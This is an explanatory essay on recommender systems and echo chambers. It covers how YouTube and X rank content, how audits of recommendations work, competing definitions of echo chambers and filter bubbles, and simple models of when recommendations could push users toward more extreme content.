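# Do recommender systems create echo chambers? Testing whether recommendations grow more extreme

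## How recommender systems choose content, and how the worry about them arose

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or share. They fill the YouTube homepage, the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) and the rows of titles on Netflix. Platforms use them because nobody could browse the whole catalogue, which on YouTube runs to billions of videos. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations account for more viewing there than channel subscriptions or search. Critics have long complained that personalized media surround people with views they already hold, in an "echo chamber" or "filter bubble". Since 2018, critics have also made the harsher complaint that recommendations lead people, step by step, towards extreme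 material.

### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Recommender systems choose content in stages because a model that can predict one person's taste well is too slow to run on every item in the catalogue. An early stage, candidate generation, cuts the catalogue down to a pool of plausible items. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, puts a typical pool at about 500 items out of potentially millions. A ranking model then scores each item in the pool by how engaging the user will probably find it, and the highest-scoring items appear at the top of the screen. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already called this split between candidate generation and ranking "classic".

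The software bases much of its prediction on what other people did. Goodrow, writing on YouTube's blog, gives the example of a tennis fan. If others who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the software may recommend jazz to the fan, even if he has never played a jazz video.

Outsiders can see the machinery best at X, which published much of its code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, trace a request through it. When someone opens the For You feed, the software collects about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. A simple statistical model thins them out. A neural network then takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and estimates for each remaining post the probability of a reply, a retweet, a like, a click on the author's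 profile, a negative reaction and so on. The final step combines these estimates into one score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the estimated probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight X gives that response. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5.

Two invented posts show how the weights affect ranking. For post A, the network estimates a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, which gives a weighted score of 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. For post B, it estimates 0.5% for a reply, 5% for a retweet and 40% for a like, which gives about 0.32, so A ranks slightly higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, and the one for replies had dropped to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, A would score 0.16 and B about 0.28, so B would rank higher even though the posts and the reader had not changed. Li and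 Gao distinguish between estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, and setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform.

After that, the platform records what the user does with the list and trains the model on the record. YouTube does this continually. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a user's watch history (roughly the last 100 videos), some facts about the user and the video now playing, and learns to predict which video the user clicked next. It trains on about 250 million such examples a day. People can only click on what they find or what the platform shows them, so the record mixes their tastes with the system's earlier choices, which makes it hard to assign blame.

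YouTube has also changed what its models predict. At first it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. It then used clicks and, from 2012, the time people spent watching. According to Goodrow, the switch to watch time immediately cut views by 20%. YouTube later added surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who skip the survey. Its two goals for the system are now to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction.

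Some recommenders are now built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. PLUM adapts Google's Gemini language model to pick candidates, and YouTube uses it in production. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker at Netflix built on a language model. X released its code a second time on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the ranking now runs on a design taken from Grok-1, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The notes to xAI's *X algorithm* (2026) describe a further update in May. Replacing a model can greatly change what people see. A comparison by He and colleagues between PLUM and the model that had supplied most of YouTube's recommendations counted how many different videos made up 95% of what each one put on screen. PLUM's count was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical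 clips. Findings about the recommender of 2019 therefore apply to a specific version of the software, much of which is probably no longer in use.

### Where recommendations appear

A platform usually has several recommenders, or one that behaves differently in different places, which researchers call surfaces. YouTube says its homepage relies mainly on watch history. The Up Next list, which appears beside a video while it plays and which many studies call the sidebar, is based mostly on the current video, with some personal suggestions mixed in.

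A social feed such as X's For You works differently, because half of the posts it chooses from come from accounts the user follows. If a conservative's feed is full of conservatives, that may be mostly because of whom she follows, not how the feed ranks posts. YouTube deliberately does not use viewers' social networks in this way, although their subscriptions do affect its recommendations.

### Following recommendations from outside

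Suppose a researcher opens a new YouTube account and plays a television report about a city election, the *seed*. She then plays the top suggestion in the Up Next list, a commentator discussing the result (*depth* 1). The top suggestion beside that video is an interview with a losing candidate (depth 2), and the top suggestion beside the interview is a video alleging that the count was rigged (depth 3). This sequence of videos is a *recommendation path*, and depth is the number of steps taken along it. Because clicking by hand is slow, she will probably write a program that runs a *sock puppet*, an automated account or browser that imitates a user. Recording a platform's recommendations from outside, under controlled conditions, is called an *audit*.

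The results depend a lot on how she sets up the test. She can leave the account blank or first have it watch fifty videos of one kind to give it a history. She can then follow the top suggestion each time, pick one at random, or record every branch. With ten suggestions per video, there are 10,000 paths at depth 4. Recording them all shows what a viewer could reach, and following the top suggestion shows one possible path, but neither shows which paths people actually take.

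An audit's result can depend on which part of the site it examines. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), sock puppet accounts watched many videos on an assigned topic. The topic then took up more of their homepages, but the suggestions beside each video hardly changed. Researchers who checked only those suggestions would have concluded that watch history barely matters.

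### How the charge arose

The worry about echo chambers is older than the recommender systems it is now applied to. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the phrase "echo chamber" in 2001, with his book *Republic.com* and a companion essay titled *Echo Chambers*. He was mostly concerned with people filtering for themselves. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) lists services such as Zatso.com, where users picked the news stories they wanted, and calls the result "the Daily Me", a name borrowed from the technologist Nicholas Negroponte. One item on the list, the TiVo television recorder, did suggest programmes based on its owner's tastes. Sunstein feared the loss of chance encounters with unfamiliar views and the loss of experiences that a whole society shares.

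Sunstein also argued that like-minded company makes people more extreme. He drew on research on group polarization, which found that after a group discusses an issue, its members tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. A group of moderately pro-feminist women, for instance, becomes more strongly pro-feminist. Sunstein gave two explanations. Members hear many arguments for their side and few against, and they shift towards the dominant view so that the others will keep thinking well of them. Both explanations concern people talking to each other. Sunstein expected similar movement among the audience of a conservative radio show, but this extends the finding beyond group discussion, and someone alone with a list of videos is even less like the groups in the original research. He later applied the argument to social media, and in *A prison of our own design*, Sunstein (2017)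 still described people "sorting themselves" into communities of the like-minded.

The internet activist Eli Pariser shifted the blame to software in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that companies such as Google and Facebook were tailoring results and feeds to each user's past behaviour, so that people saw a selection they had not asked for and could not tell what was left out. His main complaint was that users were getting more of the same.

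The claim that recommendations grow more extreme reached a wide public on 10 March 2018, when the New York Times published the opinion piece *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* by Zeynep Tufekci, of the University of North Carolina. Tufekci (2018) wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, it soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September. Videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and jogging to ultramarathons. She argued that Google earns more the longer people watch, and that its software apparently promoted ever stronger material because it kept them watching. Whether ranking by engagement has this effect is a question for both theory and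 measurement.

This was thin evidence. Tufekci did not report how many videos she watched or how she chose among suggestions, and she had no comparison for her results. She admitted that good data was hard to get. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, a report in Fortune magazine, called the exercise unscientific but added that the Wall Street Journal had reached similar conclusions. The Journal had worked with Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whose tracking program Tufekci also cited, so the Journal's findings and Chaslot's program were not independent support. She also cited Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, who had started an account from a search for "crisis actor", the conspiracy theorists' term for a supposedly fake victim of a shooting. By following the Up Next suggestions, he found a network of some 9,000 conspiracy videos.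 The number is striking, but paths branch so quickly that all of these videos may lie within a few steps of the start, and a search for "crisis actor" is not a neutral starting point.

The idea that algorithms radicalize people stuck anyway. The Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, a notice of an essay by a critic who wanted to spread the blame more widely, describes a "constant drumbeat" in the media about radicalization by algorithm and credits Tufekci with first putting the theory into words. Her theory fits poorly with Pariser's, in which a system that serves more of the same should keep showing a moderate conservative moderately conservative content, whereas in Tufekci's the system moves that person toward more extreme content.

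### What YouTube changed in 2019

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform users in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, a flat earth and blatantly false claims about 11 September. Kelleher (2019) pointed out in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on how the recommendations drifted towards such material. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of videos. These videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

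Human evaluators judge a sample of videos, with up to nine opinions on each and doctors assessing medical claims. YouTube trains models on their judgments to find similar videos across the site. In June 2019, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US views of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. It added that viewers of a borderline video might now see established news channels in the panel beside it. By December, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, the company had made more than 30 changes, and US watch time of borderline content recommended from channels viewers did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70% since January. The changes began in the United States, then spread to other English-speaking countries and later to markets including Brazil, France and Germany.

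This makes the earlier years very hard to judge. YouTube had already changed the system that a 2020 American audit tested, in the respect Tufekci complained about. If the audit found that recommendations did not lead to extreme videos, she may still have been right about 2018, and nobody outside the company can run the old system to check. Researchers can reanalyse surviving recordings from before 2019, but they cannot find out what the system would have shown the same person with a different history. YouTube's own figures do not settle the question either. They are percentages without the underlying amounts, they depend on the company's definition of borderline, and a fall in total viewing does not show whether people had been moving from milder videos to stronger ones. The changes presumably did not cover fiercely partisan videos that broke no rule and spread no harmful falsehood, so later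 audits of left-right slant may be less affected by this problem than later audits of conspiracy theories.

YouTube rejects the charge. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that recent papers had not found YouTube steering viewers towards extreme content, and that what people watch on the site mostly reflects preferences visible in the rest of their browsing. Research can in principle settle his disagreement with Tufekci, which is about whether following recommendations makes what people see or believe more extreme than it would be if they chose for themselves, or if the platform did not personalize its recommendations at all.

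## What "echo chamber" means, and whether rising extremity is part of it

Some definitions of an echo chamber require something to grow more extreme, but most researchers who write about echo chambers do not. For some of them it is enough that people hear mostly from their own side, and for others that people distrust everyone else. Many add that this "reinforces" what people already think, without explaining whether reinforcing a view changes it. One study can therefore correctly find echo chambers on YouTube while another correctly finds no drift towards extreme videos.

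In the *loose* sense, an echo chamber is repeated exposure to *congenial content*, meaning content that agrees with the user's existing views. The *strict* sense also requires *escalation*, a rise in extremity along a recommendation path or over time that exceeds what a stated baseline would produce. *Extremity* is how far an item or a belief lies from a reference point, such as the centre of a left-right scale, though studies use different reference points. A *baseline* is what the user would have seen under a specified alternative, for example without personalization.

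### The main definitions

People disagree about what kind of thing an echo chamber is. The philosophers Carey and Ventham have collected accounts that describe it as a community, a media network, a classroom or a blog.

Sunstein left the link between echo chambers and extremism open to interpretation. In *Extreme Beliefs and Echo Chambers*, Malcolm and Ranalli quote his 2007 remark that the internet serves as "a breeding ground for extremism" because it lets like-minded people talk more often and without hearing the other side. They count him among those who think echo chambers inherently make people more extreme. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) find a milder definition in his 2009 book, in which too much exposure to similar political opinions reinforces a person's existing beliefs. Perhaps the fairest reading is that Sunstein used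 "echo chamber" to mean like-minded company and expected extremism to result from it.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's 2008 book *Echo Chamber*, a study of Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and other conservative media, defines an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and insulate them from rebuttal. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* explains that magnifying means most of what people encounter agrees with them, and insulating means they do not come across the other side. Someone who reads only partisan newspapers but also watches the BBC gets the magnifying without the insulation, so she is not in an echo chamber. Researchers therefore cannot identify an echo chamber from a single platform's data. British studies that looked across people's news sources put between 6% and 8% of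 the public in partisan online news echo chambers. The researchers did not have to show that anyone's views had changed, because Jamieson and Cappella's definition requires only the potential to magnify messages.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community with a "significant disparity in trust" between members and non-members. Members actively discredit outsiders and give each other very high credibility. To belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including those that justify the distrust. When people merely fail to hear the other side, Nguyen calls this an *epistemic bubble*, which he thinks bursts easily once someone shows them what they have missed.

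In an echo chamber, contrary evidence can strengthen a belief. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant housed a child trafficking ring. Edgar Welch, who believed the theory, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. The other members of his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

Nguyen can therefore set aside studies finding that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, because in his view they are evidence against epistemic bubbles but not against echo chambers. His position is consistent, but it also means that much of the evidence against echo chambers doesn't apply to his version, and testing it would require measuring distrust directly. Nguyen and the Reuters Institute both start from Jamieson and Cappella's book, but he would examine whom people trust, while the institute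 would examine what they see.

Computer scientists tend to define echo chambers through networks. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of such definitions, first describes an environment that reinforces a user's opinions through repeated contact with similar people or sources. It then turns this into a formula. Give each user i a belief position bᵢ. The user is in an echo chamber if she has at least some minimum number of neighbours in the network, if everything in her feed comes from them, and if every neighbour j satisfies

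‖bⱼ − bᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference in belief that still counts as similar. The reinforcement has dropped out somewhere between the words and the formula. A moderate whose opinions have not budged in ten years meets all the conditions, provided that her friends are moderates too.

Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Google's DeepMind, define an echo chamber as the effect in which repeated exposure to an item, or a category of items, reinforces a user's interest in it, positively or negatively. This definition keeps the idea of reinforcement but drops almost everything else, including the need for politics or other people. If a system keeps showing someone chess videos and he grows ever keener on chess, or comes to loathe the videos, that is an echo chamber. The definition requires the user's interest to change, and the team worked out mathematically when it would do so without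 limit. But they measured the change from where the user started, not from a political centre, and the videos can stay the same throughout.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, distinguish three patterns in YouTube's recommendations. In an *echo chamber*, recommendations differ with users' partisanship or watch history. In a *content rabbit hole*, the ideology of the current or a recently watched video shapes the ideology of the next suggestions. In a *radicalization pathway*, recommendations become both more extreme and narrower over time. Only the radicalization pathway involves escalation, and it also requires narrowing, so recommendations that became more extreme but more varied would not qualify.

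The same team used these terms differently in 2022. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* described echo chambers as "static" and used "rabbit hole" for the whole process by which someone starts with varied content and ends up in an ideologically extreme echo chamber. Unlike the team's 2026 definition of a content rabbit hole, that meaning included escalation. A reader who missed the change might think the team had reversed itself when it reported strong evidence of rabbit holes in 2026.

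"Filter bubble" also has several meanings. Pariser, who coined the term, wrote of "a unique universe of information for each of us". Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, point out that he also used it for the loss of chance encounters, for stronger confirmation bias and for the way stories about sex and power crowd out others. The Reuters Institute treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) distinguishes the two terms by scale, with filter bubbles around individuals and echo chambers around groups. Jiang and colleagues mean only that a recommender serves a limited selection of content. Their usage is close to the most practical one, in which a *filter bubble* is a limited selection of content produced by algorithmic personalization, whether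 or not the content becomes more extreme.

### Four claims that can be true separately

*Echo chamber dynamics on social media* (2026) puts the mixed findings in this field down partly to the fact that the echo chamber hypothesis is not a single testable claim. It can, however, be split into four:

- **Congenial exposure:** the user mostly sees content that agrees with her.
- **Narrowing:** the range of content she sees shrinks over time, whatever its extremity.
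- **Escalation of what is shown:** the content becomes more extreme, by more than it would under the baseline.
- **Escalation of what is believed:** her own views become more extreme, by more than they would under the baseline.

Suppose a user sits at +0.4 on a left-right scale from −1 to +1. If a platform shows her videos between +0.3 and +0.5 for a year, she has only congenial exposure. If her videos range from −0.2 to +1.0 in January and from +0.3 to +0.5 in December, the range has narrowed, but the average may have been +0.4 all along. If they instead range from +0.3 to +0.5 in January and from +0.7 to +0.9 in December, the range is just as wide, but all the videos are more extreme. That is escalation of what is shown, as long as the same shift would not have happened under the baseline.

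Her beliefs need not change with the recommendations. She might watch the videos at +0.8, find them silly and stay at +0.4. Or she might drift to +0.7 even though the videos she is shown stay equally mild. If she watches her opponents' videos because she enjoys being annoyed, the platform could show her increasingly extreme left-wing ones. Her recommendations would then escalate without creating an echo chamber in either sense.

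Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, make a related distinction between what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. They hold that a change in what people think is essential, because there seems to be no problem if users are not influenced by what they see. This goes a little too far, since a platform that steers viewers to extreme channels brings those channels an audience even if the average viewer's opinions don't change. But they are right that a study of recommendations alone cannot show that people changed their minds.

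Set against the four claims, the definitions look like this:

| Definition | What it requires | Must anything become more extreme? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamieson and Cappella | An enclosed media space that can magnify messages and insulate them from rebuttal | No |
| Nguyen | A large gap in trust between members and outsiders | No |
| *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, formula | Neighbours with similar beliefs, who supply the whole feed | No |
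| Jiang and colleagues | Repeated exposure that reinforces interest in an item | The user's interest must strengthen, but the content can stay the same |
| Brown and colleagues, echo chamber | Recommendations that differ with partisanship or watch history | No |
| Brown and colleagues, radicalization pathway | Recommendations that grow more extreme and narrower | Yes, what the system shows |

Sunstein is missing from the table because the answer depends on which reading of him is correct.

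### The argument for the strict sense

Someone who thinks that constant agreement is not enough for an echo chamber can argue as follows:

1. An echo chamber reinforces the views of the people in it.
2. To reinforce a view is to make it stronger or more extreme.
3. People can see like-minded content constantly without their views becoming stronger or more extreme.
4. So seeing like-minded content constantly is not enough to be in an echo chamber.

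The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim that echo chambers reinforce views has wide support. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang et al., 2024) reports that researchers frequently define echo chambers as environments in which a user's opinion "gets reinforced" through repeated contact with similar peers or sources. The claim that constant agreement can leave people unchanged also seems safe. Plenty of people have read the same party's newspaper for decades and remain as lukewarm about the party as they were at the start.

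The weak point is the phrase "stronger or more extreme", which conflates two different things. A man who thinks taxes should fall slightly may become certain of it. His view is then stronger, but he still wants only a slight cut. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein that shows how this could happen without any change in what a person sees. Someone looks through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident in the headline because he treats each copy as fresh evidence. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives a reason to expect a change in what people believe, or in how firmly they believe it, but no reason to expect that the content itself must become more extreme.

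Reinforcing a view also need not make it more extreme, because reinforcement may only stop the view from fading. People forget arguments and lose interest in causes, and regular reminders can prevent this. The communication researcher Joseph Klapper, as Stray and colleagues recall, called mass communication an "agent of reinforcement", which he contrasted with changing people's minds. Suppose a user's views stand at +0.6 and would slip to +0.4 over a year if he stopped hearing from his own side, but congenial videos keep them at +0.6. A before-and-after study would find no change, even though the videos have left him 0.2 more extreme than he would otherwise have been. A defender of the strict sense can count this as an effect, and probably should, but then she has given up the requirement that extremity rise over time.

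A different difficulty arises for people who are already at the end of the scale. A flat-earther who is completely certain, and who talks only to other flat-earthers, cannot become more extreme. If an echo chamber needs escalation, he is not in one, although he looks like the clearest case there is. Sometimes this is just a fault of the measure, since a survey that stops at 10 cannot record an 11. But confidence really does have a maximum, and Stray and colleagues expect feedback between users and recommenders to level off in any case, if only because people have a limited number of hours to watch. (Jiang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by letting interest grow without bound.)

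The strict definition could be reworded to cover the flat-earther by requiring either that his views became more extreme in the past or that the same surroundings would push a milder person further. Jamieson and Cappella's use of "potential" to describe magnification fits the second version. Both versions seem reasonable, but they make the claim harder to test, because a researcher would need to find records from before he joined or watch milder newcomers.

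Harmless hobbies raise a third objection. Nguyen believes he has seen echo chambers form around diets, ways of raising children and the exercise programme CrossFit, and Malcolm and Ranalli add video games and pop artists. It would be strange to call a fan of one singer an extremist, which counts against the view that an echo chamber must end in extremism. But the strict sense requires only that extremity rise. Tufekci's jogger, whom YouTube led on to ultramarathons, would have escalated without becoming dangerous. Some hobbies have no scale of extremity, though, and it is hard to say what a more extreme opinion about a singer would be, unless it means liking her more.

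Given these objections, the argument supports only a weaker claim, that an echo chamber must leave people's views stronger or more extreme than they would otherwise have been. Mere exposure still doesn't meet that condition. But the argument doesn't show that everyone who uses the term loosely is mistaken, since many of them define it by who talks to whom and say nothing about reinforcement. The strict sense is better understood as a choice of meaning, and there is good reason to choose it when testing Tufekci's complaint, because she objected to the direction in which the recommendations moved.

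### Extreme beliefs as a part of echo chambers or a result

Malcolm and Ranalli ask whether extreme beliefs are part of what an echo chamber *is* or only something that echo chambers often *cause*. They answer that it depends on how "extreme" and "echo chamber" are defined, and go through the combinations of definitions.

A belief can be extreme in its content, either because few people hold it or because society regards it as dangerous. Neither test works perfectly. Only about 4% of Americans call themselves atheists, but it would be odd to call the astronomer Carl Sagan an extreme believer for that reason. The dehumanizing beliefs of the Nazis may have been ordinary in 1930s Germany, but they still seem extreme. A belief can also be extreme in attitude, whatever its content, if a person holds it with far more confidence than is reasonable or refuses to consider objections. An entrepreneur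 who is certain of success without evidence has an extreme belief in this sense.

Malcolm and Ranalli prefer to think of an echo chamber as a space where agreeable information circulates and contrary information is at least partly blocked. On that definition, echo chambers can lead to extreme beliefs, but they don't have to. For example, people who hear only that human activity is warming the climate are in an echo chamber, but the belief they end up with is neither rare nor dangerous. On Nguyen's definition, however, members of an echo chamber trust insiders too much and outsiders too little. If we judge extremity by attitude and count beliefs that rest on such unjustified trust as extreme, then every echo chamber contains extreme beliefs by definition.

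This is the closest any of these accounts comes to making extremity essential, but it still falls short of the strict sense because it concerns how extreme beliefs are, not whether they are becoming more extreme. A child who grows up in a closed sect may be completely certain from the start and stay just as certain for life.

One of Malcolm and Ranalli's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In a Pew Research Center survey, 34% of American evangelicals called climate change a serious problem, compared with 57% of all adults. Only 4% of evangelicals said that sermons discuss it a great deal or quite a bit. Malcolm and Ranalli conjecture that churches are keeping the subject out of view and that an echo chamber helps explain the gap in concern. The evidence for this is thin, because a lack of discussion in sermons does not mean that churchgoers hear denial repeated, and a single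 survey cannot show whether anyone's views became more extreme at church.

### The Colorado experiment

There is better evidence that like-minded people can make each other's views more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. Participants met in groups, usually of six, with others from their own city to discuss whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. They gave their opinions privately before and after the discussion, and each group also tried to reach a joint decision.

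After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers, and opinions within the groups had become more alike. Sunstein had based his warning about the internet on this effect, known as group polarization. Malcolm and Ranalli single out the conservatives' views on climate, which went from neutral to opposed after they talked to each other. They take this as a change in the content of a belief, since the conservatives adopted a new position rather than becoming surer of an old one.

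In terms of the four claims, the experiment supports escalation in what people believe after congenial exposure, but it didn't involve recommendations. The researchers chose who was in each group, and the participants supplied the arguments. A person in a discussion has to state a position in front of others and may care what they think of her. She can ask a question and get an answer that fits her doubts, and if the others become bolder as they talk, she will hear bolder arguments. None of this happens when a person watches recommended videos alone. The videos are already made, and she can stop watching without offending anyone.

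Some of the effect might carry over, since one-sided arguments could persuade a lone viewer too, and comment sections bring back a little of the social pressure. A feed such as X's, where people reply to each other, is probably more like the Colorado groups than YouTube's homepage is. But we can't use the size of the shift in Colorado to estimate the size of any shift caused by a ranking system. To connect the two, we would need to know whether the system gives people more one-sided or more extreme content than they would have found without it.

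### How the chosen definition shapes the finding

Reviews of the research suggest that much of the disagreement about whether echo chambers exist comes from differences in what researchers measured. Albert and colleagues (2026) coded 40 empirical studies of filter bubbles and found that the studies used the term for three different things. Some measured the system's output, such as the variety of political content in a news site's recommendations. Others measured what people clicked on or watched, and called it a bubble when that became less varied. A third set tracked whether users' preferences grew stronger or shifted. A platform could easily show a filter bubble on one of these measures but not on another. None of the three requires evidence that recommended content became more extreme.

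Even the same study can be given different labels. Jiang and colleagues called the reinforcement of a user's interest an echo chamber and reserved "filter bubble" for the limited selection of content. Albert and colleagues classify Jiang's paper under a type of filter bubble, the "preference-reinforcement bubble", which they say is caused mainly by the recommender, whereas an echo chamber is caused mainly by the user's own choices. The distinction is sensible, but researchers who use it can't name what they have found until they know its cause, which is usually the point in dispute. Albert and colleagues picked their 40 studies to cover the variety of approaches, so the sample does not show how common each approach is.

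Findings also vary with the type of data used. *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, a 2021 review by Terren and Borge, covered 55 studies. Every study that found clear evidence of echo chambers used digital traces, such as records of who shared what. Every study that found no evidence relied on what people reported about themselves. Both kinds of data can mislead. People misremember what they read, and they may like to think of themselves as open-minded. Traces usually come from one platform and mostly capture its most active users. A woman who shares only left-wing articles on Facebook but watches the evening news with her conservative husband would appear to be in an echo chamber in the trace data but not in a survey.

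Hartmann and colleagues found much the same in a larger review of 129 studies. They counted 69 supporting the existence of echo chambers, 34 with mixed results and 25 with little or no support. Echo chambers turned up in most studies of *homophily*, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, but not in most studies of the content people came across, especially across all their media. The result can also depend on the type of connection measured. One study of Catalan members of parliament on Twitter found separate camps in their network of relations but not in their network of retweets. Hartmann and colleagues also note that hardly anyone has tested Nguyen's version, which would need evidence about trust.

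The count of 69 to 25 does not establish that echo chambers exist in the strict sense. The supporting studies found clusters of like-minded users, which shows at most congenial exposure. Nearly a third of all the studies linked echo chambers to polarization, but they mostly measured it as the distance between the average positions of opposing communities. That distance may have grown over time, or it may have already existed when members joined. Most of this research is correlational, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, and only 14 of the 129 studies examined extremism.

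## When a recommender would push users towards extremes

For recommendations to cause escalation, something has to keep pulling the user outwards. An invented model shows roughly what that would take.

### A model of the pull

Suppose a user's position is x, where 0 is neutral and 1 is the extreme. The system shows her items at k times her position. If k is 1, the items are exactly as extreme as she is, and if k is 1.1, they are 10% more extreme. Each item moves her a fraction a of the way towards it, so her new position is

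x + a(kx − x) = x(1 + a(k − 1))

Each step therefore multiplies x by the same number. Here is where a user who starts at 0.30 and moves a tenth of the way each time (a = 0.1) ends up after 100 items:

| k | Items compared with the user | Multiplier per step | Position after 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% milder | 0.99 | about 0.11 |
| 1.0 | Equally extreme | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 10% more extreme | 1.01 | about 0.81 |

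With k at 1, she could watch any number of videos that match her views and still be at 0.30, so in this model congenial content alone causes no escalation. The items must also be more extreme than she is, and they must influence her. If a were 0, a system with k at 1.1 would keep showing her items at 0.33, and neither her position nor the recommendations would become more extreme.

The pull can be too small to notice. At k = 1.1 her first item is at 0.33, which few viewers could tell apart from 0.30, and yet 100 such items take her most of the way to the extreme. (Above about 0.91 the climb slows, because the system would need items beyond 1.)

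The recommender may not have caused all of that rise. If she searched for herself and picked items 5% more extreme than her own position, she would reach about 0.49 after 100 items, so the recommender would have caused only the rise from 0.49 to 0.81. If her own choices also had a k of 1.1, she would reach 0.81 without the recommender, and it would have caused none of the rise.

A user's recommendations can also become more extreme much faster than her views do. If each video in YouTube's Up Next list is 10% more extreme than the current one, a user who starts with a video scored 0.30 for extremeness will reach one scored about 0.78 after ten clicks, whether or not her views have changed. Tufekci described something closer to this than to a slow drift in opinion.

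The model's weakest assumption is that people move towards what they see. In the Colorado experiment, whole groups ended up more extreme than they had started, which you would not expect if people only moved towards each other's positions. If congenial videos had the same effect on a lone viewer, and each moved her 0.003 further in the direction she already leaned, 100 videos would take her from 0.30 to 0.60 even with k at exactly 1. People can also move away from what they see. A conservative who keeps seeing furious left-wing posts may move further right even without congenial content. So k > 1 is the condition for escalation only if people move towards what they watch, and experiments on attitudes are needed to test whether they do.

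### Theories of feedback loops, 2019 to 2021

The model assumes a value for k. Three papers from 2019 to 2021 instead tried to derive runaway change, or at least narrowing, from how users and recommenders react to each other. They are now partly of historical interest, because YouTube and X rank with much larger neural networks than the systems they study, but people still cite them as evidence that recommenders create echo chambers.

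Jiang and colleagues gave each user an interest score for every item, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. They measured how far her interests had moved by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes in her scores since the start. They called the loop *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit at some point, even if it later falls back below it, and *strongly degenerate* if it eventually stays above any given limit.

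For an item that the system keeps showing forever, weak degeneracy requires only that there be some level of interest above which another showing always has some chance of raising interest, and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. Even a score that goes up or down on a coin toss meets this condition, so weak degeneracy is little evidence that a recommender pushes users towards extremes. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that once interest is far from neutral, showings push it further out on average by at least some minimum. In the simplest version of the theory, each showing multiplies interest by a constant and adds another constant. If the multiplier is above 1, interest grows exponentially (unless it starts exactly at its balance point), and if it is between −1 and 1, interest settles down. The multiplier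 in the k model is 1 + a(k − 1), which is above 1 exactly when k is.

The team then simulated a user with 100 items to choose from. At each of 5,000 steps the system showed her five, and each click, or failure to click, changed her interest in an item by up to 0.01. They tried five recommenders, including one given her exact interests and one that picked at random. All but the random one soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items. Random recommendations still moved her interests away from where they started, but much more slowly. On this theory, the user's reactions determine whether her interests keep moving away from where they started, and the recommender affects how fast. The most effective remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that the system never has to show any one item indefinitely.

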